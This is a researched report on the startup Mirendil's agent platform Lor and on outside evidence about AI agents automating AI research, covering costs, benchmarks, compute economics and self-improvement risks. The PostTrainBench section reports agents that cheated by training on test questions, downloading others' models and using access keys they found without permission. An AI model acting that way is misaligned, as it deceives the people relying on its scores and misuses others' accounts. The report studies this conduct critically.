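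That result is encouraging for Mirendil. If good coordination saves that much, customers have a reason to pay for software that organises the agents, even when they could rent the same models elsewhere. The result also makes "hundreds of agents" a poor selling point, since a system that needs 500 agents for a job may be worse organised than one that needs 50.

### What the robotics team would pay

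Lor is free during the test, but it's unclear from accounts of it whether that includes the models' tokens or any rented chips. Somebody will have to pay for both eventually. Prime Agent's rewrite used about 100 million tokens per agent. The table is based on the assumptions that the robotics team has 50 agents, that each uses the same number of tokens, and that the tokens cost an average of $1 per million.

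| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' tokens | 5 billion tokens at $1 per million | $5,000 |
| Training | 1,000 runs of one chip-hour each, at $2.50 | $2,500 |
| Engineers | two people for a month, at $150,000 a year each | $25,000 |

The token price could easily be several times too high or too low, because models vary widely in price and companies often charge less for text that a model has recently read. Even so, the agents may well cost more than the training they supervise when the model being trained is this small. The biggest expense is the engineers' time, most of which they spend on work that Lor doesn't do.

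Hiring a machine learning specialist for three months at $300,000 a year would cost $75,000, so Mirendil could charge the team a good deal for Lor and still save it money. Mirendil hasn't published a price, and MoveTheNeedle.news points out that a small team will need to know how much computing a project would use and what it would cost once the free test ends.

But the team has cheaper options than a specialist. Brethof AI's *awesome-ai-coding-agents* (2026), a comparison of 26 coding tools, includes Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Antigravity CLI, which all run in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. People who already pay for ChatGPT Plus can use Codex, and Antigravity has a free tier. An engineer could ask any of the three to write the training code and run it on a rented chip. Claude Code can also pass parts of a job to sub-agents, which Willison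 compares to Cursor's planners and workers. Prime Agent, another option, has more than 300,000 downloads.

For a job as small as the drift detector, a few of these agents working for two weeks might do as well as 50 working for four days. Lor would be more useful to a team with hundreds of experiments to run on dozens of machines and nobody to manage them, which sounds more like an AI company than a robotics team.

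### Running on competitors' models

Lor's users can choose between Mirendil's own models, open models such as Kimi and DeepSeek, and the closed models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They could have GPT check what Claude has written, for example, much as Prime Intellect had a different model review each piece of code. Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to sell a product that sends work to a competitor.

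However, the companies behind the closed models can raise Mirendil's costs or compete with it. Suppose a customer pays Mirendil $1,000 for a job and $700 of that goes to Anthropic for tokens. If Anthropic raises its prices by 20%, Mirendil's share falls from $300 to $160. Even without raising prices, Anthropic could offer the same service for $800, which would leave Mirendil $100 if it matched the price. Google is a shareholder and supplies computing under a contract that 智东西 values at more than $100 million, but it also develops one of the models in Lor and offers a competing coding agent.

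A supplier can also cut off or limit access, as Anthropic did when it blocked advanced AI research in Claude Fable 5. A block like that probably wouldn't affect the drift detector, but it could stop a user who wanted Lor's agents to invent a better way to pretrain language models, which is the kind of work Mirendil does itself.

Anthropic's 2025 terms of use barred business customers from using its services to build competing products, including by training competing models. OpenAI's 2025 terms barred the use of its models' output to develop competing models. Companies revise such terms often, so a customer would have to check the current wording.

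Terms like these don't forbid using Claude or GPT for machine learning in general. The robotics team should have no trouble, because a drift detector doesn't compete with Claude. A materials-science group that trains a model to answer chemists' questions is in a less certain position, because Claude and GPT answer them too. A company that trained a general coding model would plainly be competing with them.

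Avoiding distillation, as Mirendil did with Mirendil-Base, may not be enough to comply with suppliers' terms. If GPT writes the program that trains a model, that program is also output. Anthropic's wording was broader and covered any use of the service to build a competing product. A supplier can let a customer do what its standard terms forbid, and Mirendil may have such an agreement. Accounts of Lor don't mention one or explain whether the terms would allow a customer's project.

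Open models are the obvious alternative to buying from competitors. Prime Agent's rewrite used more than 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, so an open model can already handle a very large software job, at least one with good checks. Mirendil's own models would give it the most independence, but Fern scores low on agent tasks, which suggests that it can't yet replace the best closed models. Until it can, Mirendil needs its competitors to keep selling to it, or open models to stay nearly as good as theirs.

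### Who uses it so far?

Mirendil is the only known regular user of Lor, and says it runs on the platform every day. 智东西, MoveTheNeedle.news, EconoTimes and Rojas describe Lor, but none of them quotes anyone outside the company who has tried it. 智东西 lists outside users' experience among the questions Mirendil urgently needs to answer.

Mirendil uses Lor every day, which shows that it is good enough for people who can fix it when it breaks. Rojas describes the platform as built to do the work of an entire AI lab, and the people who most need that don't have a lab. An account from chemists or roboticists who had used Lor would therefore be more useful than another demonstration by Mirendil, especially if they reported how many of the agents' results were wrong and how they noticed.

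## How well do AI agents do AI research when others measure it?

AI agents can now finish many research tasks that would take a skilled person several hours, as long as a computer can check the result. They do much worse when a person has to judge it. Mirendil divided the work on Mirendil-Base similarly, with one researcher judging and the agents doing most of the rest. Outside measurements therefore give some idea of whether others could repeat the project.

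### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and recorded how long they took when they succeeded. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the curve has the form

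chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where k controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which it reaches 50%. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model should finish 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour ones. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. An agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

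In February, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. Although she works at METR, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. By May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

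*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published in November and adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

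*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's earlier data, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one professional differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 or 28 hours.

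*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found another problem. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. Models have certainly improved quickly, but the exact horizon deserves little weight.

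METR's tasks also need no background knowledge, so that a contractor can do them. Work inside a laboratory usually depends on recent experiments and on things nobody wrote down. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people grade the whole result rather than running automatic tests. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. By that standard, the 102 agents that built 100 practice environments on Lor did a short task 100 times.

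### Agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* measures how well agents can post-train language models, one of the jobs Mirendil wants to automate. An agent has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve a small base model's score on a test. It can search the web and choose its own data and training method, but it gets no starter code or human help, and the final score is an average over four base models and seven tests, according to Epoch AI. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers.

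Even 23.2% slightly overstates what the agent achieved. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on the benchmark, points out that the base models score 18.1% without further training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. The best agent therefore closed only about 15% of the gap between good prompting and the official models (5.1 of 33 points).

But ten hours on an H100 costs about $25 at the price assumed earlier, and the official models came from laboratories with far more compute and staff. It would be fairer to compare the agents with a human expert given the same ten hours. Agents have also improved since the spring, so a current one would probably score higher.

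Agents sometimes beat a model's own developer on narrow targets. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent only had to raise that one score, whereas Google needed a model that was good at many things. A company with a specialised problem wants roughly what the agent achieved, so this result is more encouraging for Mirendil's customers than the agents' average result.

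*PostTrainBench* reports that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that somebody else had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. A customer who looked only at the final score might pay for a model that had memorised the test, and could also be in trouble if the agent had used somebody else's account.

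Pretraining experiments suit agents better. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a system in which a person writes instructions in plain English and an agent changes the code that trains a small language model. The agent tests each change in a five-minute run, keeps it if the score improves, and then tries another. The public version has about 630 lines of code and needs a single chip, according to Karpathy's post as quoted by Garry's List.

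Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in one two-day trial and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then made the same 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. This speedup on a second model makes it unlikely that the changes had only looked useful by luck.

Only one experiment in 35 led to an improvement, but the agent spared researchers the tedium of running the other 680 themselves. The conditions were close to ideal, though, with one file to edit, one number to improve and a result every five minutes. On a large model the same comparison can take days, and many changes that help in the first five minutes stop helping later.

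### Agents that choose the question

Writing a research paper is a harder test, because the agent has to find a question worth asking and persuade experts that it has answered it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks like this. When frontier agents did open-ended AI research and wrote it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers.

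Leading machine learning conferences reject most human papers too, so rejection alone would prove little. The word "unambiguously" is more damaging because it suggests that the papers weren't close to being accepted. Reproducing a published paper would be easier, because someone has already picked the question and shown that it has an answer.

METR reported similar results in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task where no program can look up the right answer.

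The failures in these two results differ in how much work they can waste. An engineer can throw away a bad evaluation design after losing an afternoon, but an agent that can't tell a good argument from a bad one may accept its own false result and build on it for a week. Even in their own tests, METR's staff don't rely on software alone to check agents' work. Programs search the agents' runs for signs of cheating, several people review the suspicious ones, and the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

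### What the laboratories say about themselves

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

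In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without a person stepping in. The table shows the figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended heavily on the type of task. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

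Whether a 46% success rate saves any time depends on how quickly a person can spot the failures. Take a three-hour task, and assume that a researcher checks the agent's work and does the task by hand if it is wrong. If the check takes 20 minutes, the average is

0.33 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.95 hours

which is a good saving. If the check takes two hours, the average rises to 3.62 hours, and the researcher would have been better off without the agent. The check has to take less than 46% of the time the task would. Checking whether a program runs is usually quick. Checking whether a 1% improvement is real may mean running the experiment again.

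*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the internal data to dispute forecasts based on METR's horizons. Extrapolating METR's measurements gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google. That makes OpenAI's 80% horizon about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. Google's numbers come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

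Some of the difference probably arises because requests that no one could finish sharply shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague to finish, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the curve above and k equal to 1, this cuts the horizon to a quarter of its length. If the share is 19%, the horizon falls to a twentieth. People may also step in because they have changed their minds, not because the agent has failed. Twelve minutes therefore understates what agents can do, but anyone who plans to leave one unsupervised can reasonably take it as a warning.

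Other numbers from OpenAI mainly measure how much its researchers use agents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that agents do three days of work for every day that a human researcher does. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, notes that the figure counts the hours agents spend running, so eight hours count as a day of work even if the agent makes no progress.

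The same caution applies to token counts. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but research there presumably didn't go 50 times faster.

Some researchers run up $23,000 a day in agent costs, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At that rate, a project as long as Mirendil-Base would cost $2.4 million in agents alone, about a quarter of the limit Mirendil gives for all its compute.

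Anthropic publishes less about its own research, but it let METR interview staff and see data on training runs, the scores of unreleased models and estimates of how much AI speeds up the work. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

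This is the strongest outside evidence that AI speeds up frontier research, but readers can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in May is a reason to trust METR's good faith, though it can't replace the missing data. METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found the argument inadequately supported.

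### Code, time and progress

Anthropic's 80% and Mirendil's 99% are shares of code, so they put only a loose upper limit on how much time agents save. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and agents take over all of it perfectly and instantly, the researcher can do 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as much. If instructing the agents and checking their code takes 10% of the original week, that falls to 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much.

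People are also bad at estimating the time they save. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved a lot since then. In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

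METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial was losing the tasks where AI helped most. Agents have improved again since February, so these percentages are a poor guide to the current saving. The original finding about self-reports is harder to dismiss, and laboratories still rely on self-reports.

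Making researchers faster doesn't necessarily make research faster, because their experiments may have to wait for chips. Lifland and colleagues therefore stress that a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress is much bigger than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. However, part of the public case for METR's estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. If agents are best at improving models on checkable tasks, the index will rise faster than models' ability at other tasks.

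### Will agents learn to judge research?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks, so the researchers consider the rapid gains on them a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

The way developers train agents makes this plausible. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and tests can score a program within seconds. Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take a year, and by then many other things have changed. Developers therefore can't easily train agents on as many research decisions as programming exercises.

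Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect full automation anyway. They consider AI researchers superhuman roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. All the forecasters now think AI will probably reach this point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

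Their best argument is that METR's investigation of Anthropic measured the output of a real laboratory, including its messy parts. If agents' poor judgement were a serious obstacle, it should have slowed Anthropic down, but Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lifland and colleagues were surprised too. Less than three months earlier, the chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

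Lifland and colleagues then extrapolate in several ways. One method projects models' "research taste", roughly the ability to pick good experiments, and gives July or September 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Another extends Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated the company's research tasks, and gives late 2027. A third gives mid-2028 but relies on staff estimates of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too high.

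Judgement may also be easier to train than Kapoor and colleagues suggest. Laboratories have records of thousands of old experiments, so a developer could show a model two proposals from 2025, ask which one worked, and score the answer immediately. This would turn part of research taste into a verifiable task, although it wouldn't help much with questions that nobody has asked yet.

Even so, a doubling in the pace of progress is weak evidence that agents can judge research. Progress would double if agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half as slowly as before. That other half could include the judging, and Anthropic has plenty of experienced people to do it. A fivefold acceleration would be much harder to explain this way, because agents would have to take over four-fifths of the work. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Kapoor and colleagues being right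 about judgement, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that poor judgement makes agents useless for research.

Mirendil doesn't need to be right about this to build its own models, because it keeps an experienced researcher in charge. Whether it is right matters more for customers who have never trained a model.

### Which steps have outsiders tested?

The evidence covers the steps of model building very unevenly.

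| Step | What the measurements cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | agents in *PostTrainBench* choose data for small models | cleaning and mixing trillions of tokens |
| Architecture and small experiments | Karpathy's agent makes a small model train 11% faster | new designs for large models |
| Pretraining | OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks | building the training system and running it across thousands of chips |
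| Post-training | the best agent scores 23.2%, official models 51.1% | large models and long training runs |
| Evaluation | METR's staff find none of the models' designs useful | running and checking tests that people designed |

Coverage is best for small experiments with quick scores, which fill much of a researcher's day. It is worst for engineering large training runs, the most impressive part of Mirendil-Base. OpenAI's figure for monitoring is encouraging, but monitoring a run doesn't require writing the code that keeps thousands of chips working together. The closest figure for such code is OpenAI's 25% for inference and serving code, but faults in a training system can be harder to notice.

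## Does compute become the limit once agents do the engineering?

Compute probably does become the limit for a laboratory trying to reach the frontier. Agents let a small team set up many more experiments, but someone still has to pay for the chips to run them. How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace large experiments, which nobody has measured well. A chemistry or robotics group with a narrower aim may need very little compute and is more likely to run short of data.

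### A hundred times the labour

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. A common one is

Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)

where Y is research output, K is compute and L is research labour, whether people or agents supply it. The number a sets the weight of compute, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express that ease as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 ÷ (1 − r).

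At an elasticity of zero, every idea needs a fixed amount of chip time to test, so extra researchers have to wait for chips. Researchers can partly make up for a chip shortage at higher elasticities by thinking harder about which tests to run.

Suppose a is 0.5, compute stays at 1, and agents raise labour from 1 to 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.98

so a hundred times the labour only doubles the output. The table shows how many times output grows at other values.

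| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

By this formula, a laboratory with 100 times as much compute and labour as Mirendil would produce 100 times as much research. If agents raised Mirendil's labour to the laboratory's level and nothing else changed, the gap would shrink to about 50-fold, 10-fold or 3-fold, depending on the elasticity.

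But the big laboratory has agents too, and if they also multiply its labour by 100, the gap returns to 100-fold at every elasticity in the table. Agents therefore help Mirendil catch up only if it uses them better than its rivals.

### What do the laboratories' budgets show?

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. How the laboratories responded to that change is evidence about the elasticity. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher if the elasticity is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5.

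Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58. At that value, 100 times the labour in the example above would produce about 35 times the output, and a shortage of chips would be a fairly mild problem.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate allows for the growth of frontier models. If a laboratory's research compute grows tenfold but its frontier model also takes ten times as much compute to train, the laboratory can run no more full-sized experiments than before. They therefore replaced raw compute with research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour adds nothing.

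The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption holds constant the number of full-sized experiments, the input whose effect they wanted to measure, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Any error in the training figures also appears on both sides of their equation, which would tend to lower the second estimate even if the first were right.

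The first estimate is also shaky. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. At 0.89, labour and compute are no longer good substitutes. The data also come from before agents did much research, so they describe how human researchers use chips.

Nobody has settled the question since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

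The survey could detect an elasticity near zero, but it might not distinguish 0.5 from 2. In the example above, doubling labour raises output by 33% at the lower value and 46% at the higher one, and few managers could guess that precisely. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would separate the two values much better.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at another use of compute, which is running the agents. He asks when AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. Agents have to take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human tasks don't slow progress. They also have to need less compute per task, and that need has to fall quickly enough for the same chips to handle a growing number of tasks.

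Tadepalli expresses both conditions as rates of return, each of which must exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for cheaper agents, and both 95% intervals include 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, which he says is not the probability of an acceleration. He takes his elasticity, 0.61, from earlier economic models instead of estimating it. He also leaves out the compute for experiments and training, and including it would probably make the conditions harder to meet.

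Cunningham and colleagues reach a more negative result, that AI progress can't yet sustain itself. They calculate that it would if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Even if that is right, the gain has been only about 9% per point since early 2025. At that rate, the self-improving loop Hamid describes at Mirendil would need a growing supply of chips to keep going.

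### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Better ideas have already saved a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If agents find such savings faster, a laboratory could do more with the chips it has. Agents could also design experiments more carefully and drop bad ideas before testing them in a large run.

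However, many of those savings came while laboratories were also buying more chips, and some may depend on scale. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, improvements in pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given result 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, that compounds to about 16-fold at frontier scale and 3.4-fold at small scale. A team that tests only on small models may therefore discard a method that would have worked very well on a large one.

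Some savings are also limited. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, an agent can at most double its speed. Mirendil therefore can't count on many more gains as large as the one faster kernels gave Mirendil-Base.

Much of the disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the limit, because once the laboratory has run the thousand experiments, it has to wait for more chips. To remove it, agents would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Laboratories could test how well agents do this by asking them to predict the results of past large runs from the small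 ones that preceded them.

Until agents can do that, they may worsen the chip shortage. Suppose a researcher sets up ten experiments a week and agents set up 1,000. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 1,000 experiments of eight chip-hours each would cost $20,000 a week, which Mirendil can easily afford. If each takes 1,000 chip-hours, the bill is $2.5 million a week, or $130 million a year.

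The way laboratories divide their chips suggests that experiments are hard to avoid. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Still, the laboratories might be able to manage with fewer experiments, since a company with plenty of chips has little reason to economise.

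There is evidence that labour is scarce too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the growth is less dramatic than it sounds. But OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, and it presumably wouldn't have run agents on them instead if labour were already plentiful.

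### How much compute can Mirendil buy?

In August, Mirendil signed a multi-year contract with Google Cloud worth more than $100 million, according to 新浪网's *Mirendil与谷歌云签订超1亿美元合同，以扩展自改进AI* (2026), and Neyshabur said it equaled roughly half of the seed round. The contract covers chips and managed training clusters. *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a cluster of TPU v5p chips was already running and that the Nvidia systems would follow.

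The founders emphasised different limits when they announced it. Neyshabur said that progress in AI had been "bounded by how fast humans can run the research loop", while Mehta said that training self-improving AI takes a lot of compute. Mehta also expects the mix of chips to save Mirendil and its customers money, because each job can run on the hardware that suits it best.

At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 40 million chip-hours, or about 1,500 chips running continuously if the contract lasts three years. The whole Mirendil-Base budget could have paid for roughly that many chips for three and a half months. The leading laboratories' clusters have up to several hundred thousand chips.

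Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, it spends almost $18 billion a year, or $49 million a day. Mirendil's Series A would cover about 20 days of that spending, and the Google contract would cover about two.

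The comparison exaggerates the gap in research compute, because Anthropic presumably uses much of its compute to serve customers. If only a quarter went to research, that would still be about $4.5 billion a year. Anthropic also had $16.286 billion in revenue in those six months, so it can keep paying for compute, while Mirendil has disclosed no revenue and may have to raise money again.

The gap is likely to grow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the founders' former employer, has made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion and has $131 billion on hand. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, so Anthropic is making much the same bet as Mirendil with far more chips.

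Mirendil's $1 billion would pay for at least 100 projects like Mirendil-Base, but that number falls quickly as the models grow. Doubling both the active parameters and the tokens quadruples the cost of a training run. The table assumes that a project's whole cost grows at that rate, starting from $10 million.

| Active parameters and tokens, compared with Mirendil-Base | Cost of one project | Projects for $1 billion |
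|---|---|---|
| the same | $10 million | 100 |
| 2 times as many | $40 million | 25 |
| 5 times as many | $250 million | 4 |
| 10 times as many | $1 billion | 1 |

Larger projects could cost less than this, because Mirendil can reuse its code and keep many experiments small, but they could also cost more. On the earlier assumptions, the final run of Mirendil-Base-XL might cost about $22 million. If final runs were only 10% of Mirendil's research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would cost $220 million, and $1 billion would pay for four or five such projects. Whether agents can reduce the other 90% may matter more to Mirendil than how much of the code they write.

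### When does data run out?

Mirendil expects data to become a limit alongside compute, and economists disagree about how serious that limit will be. Some of the research that Cunningham and colleagues review suggests that better methods mostly help models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage unlikely. Other work attributes most of the progress to better data. The second view fits Patel and Han's small experiments, in which newer data helped about three times as much as newer recipes.

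Agents can help with some kinds of data. They can filter web pages, though Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time gain. They can also write practice tasks for post-training, as the 102 agents on Lor seem to have done for PyTorch. This works for code because a computer can run it and check the answer, but a computer can't check a new chemical reaction in the same way.

According to 杨, teams in robotics, chip design and biomedicine could eventually pretrain models on their own data instead of lightly adapting a general model. Many groups have too little data for this. Suppose a chemistry group has records of 20,000 reactions, with 1,000 tokens in each, or 20 million tokens in all. Under a common rule of thumb from 2022, about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to pretrain a model with one million parameters, while Mirendil-Base has at least 100,000 times as many.

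The group would do better to adapt an existing model. For one with 20 billion active parameters, a single pass through the 20 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs roughly $4 at the prices assumed earlier. Even a few hundred attempts would cost less than a month of a chemist's salary. Compute is hardly a limit here, and the group would save far more from free engineering than from free chips.

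But the group would still have only 20,000 reactions. If it needs another 100,000, at $50 each in materials and labour, they will cost $5 million and, at 200 a day, take 500 days. Agents could choose more informative reactions and perhaps reduce the additional number needed to 20,000. That would be very valuable, but it would not make a six-hour reaction any faster.

A robotics group has a similar problem. With 50 robots each working 2,000 hours a year, it can record 100,000 hours of movement. Paying people $30 an hour to guide the robots would cost $3 million a year, before repairs. Simulated robots can practise much faster and more cheaply, but a simulator may get friction or the weight of a loose cable slightly wrong, so the group still has to test the result on real machines.

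In its funding announcement, Mirendil looks forward to a world in which a team can take on "what used to need an institution". Research institutions employ plenty of programmers, but they also own laboratories and instruments and have permission to use patients' records, none of which Lor can supply.

The customers with the most to gain already have a lot of data and a quick way to check a prediction, and lack only engineers. A chipmaker with ten years of test results might be one. It could hide last year's failures from the agents, have them train a model on the other nine years, and find out the same day whether the model predicts the failures.

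## What are the risks of making AI research easy to automate?

Mirendil says its mission is to "solve" recursive self-improvement, and it wants every scientist and engineer to have the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a global body to monitor the same process and slow it if necessary, according to *Don’t Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026). Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because Mirendil uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly than most people do.

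### What is it that improves?

In the strict sense of self-improvement, as Der Spiegel (2026) describes it, an AI model programs a more powerful copy of itself, that copy builds a still more powerful one, and so on. Mirendil's competitor Recursive has a similar goal. It wants AI systems that improve themselves autonomously, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

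Neyshabur sees the whole company, including its people, as the system that improves itself. Summify's *The Case for AI That Improves Itself* (2026), a machine-made summary of an interview with the founders, describes general models, specialised models and possibly human colleagues working together to build their own successors. The founders compare this system to a company, which can achieve more than one brilliant person. By this definition, Mirendil is already improving itself whenever its staff use agents to build a better model, as is any software firm that writes a better tool and uses it to write the next one.

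Safety depends on how much of the cycle has to wait for a person. Suppose a 10% improvement in an AI system leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to 20%. If each gain instead leads to another at least as large, the process continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. In both cases, a person who has to approve each step limits the pace and can stop the process.

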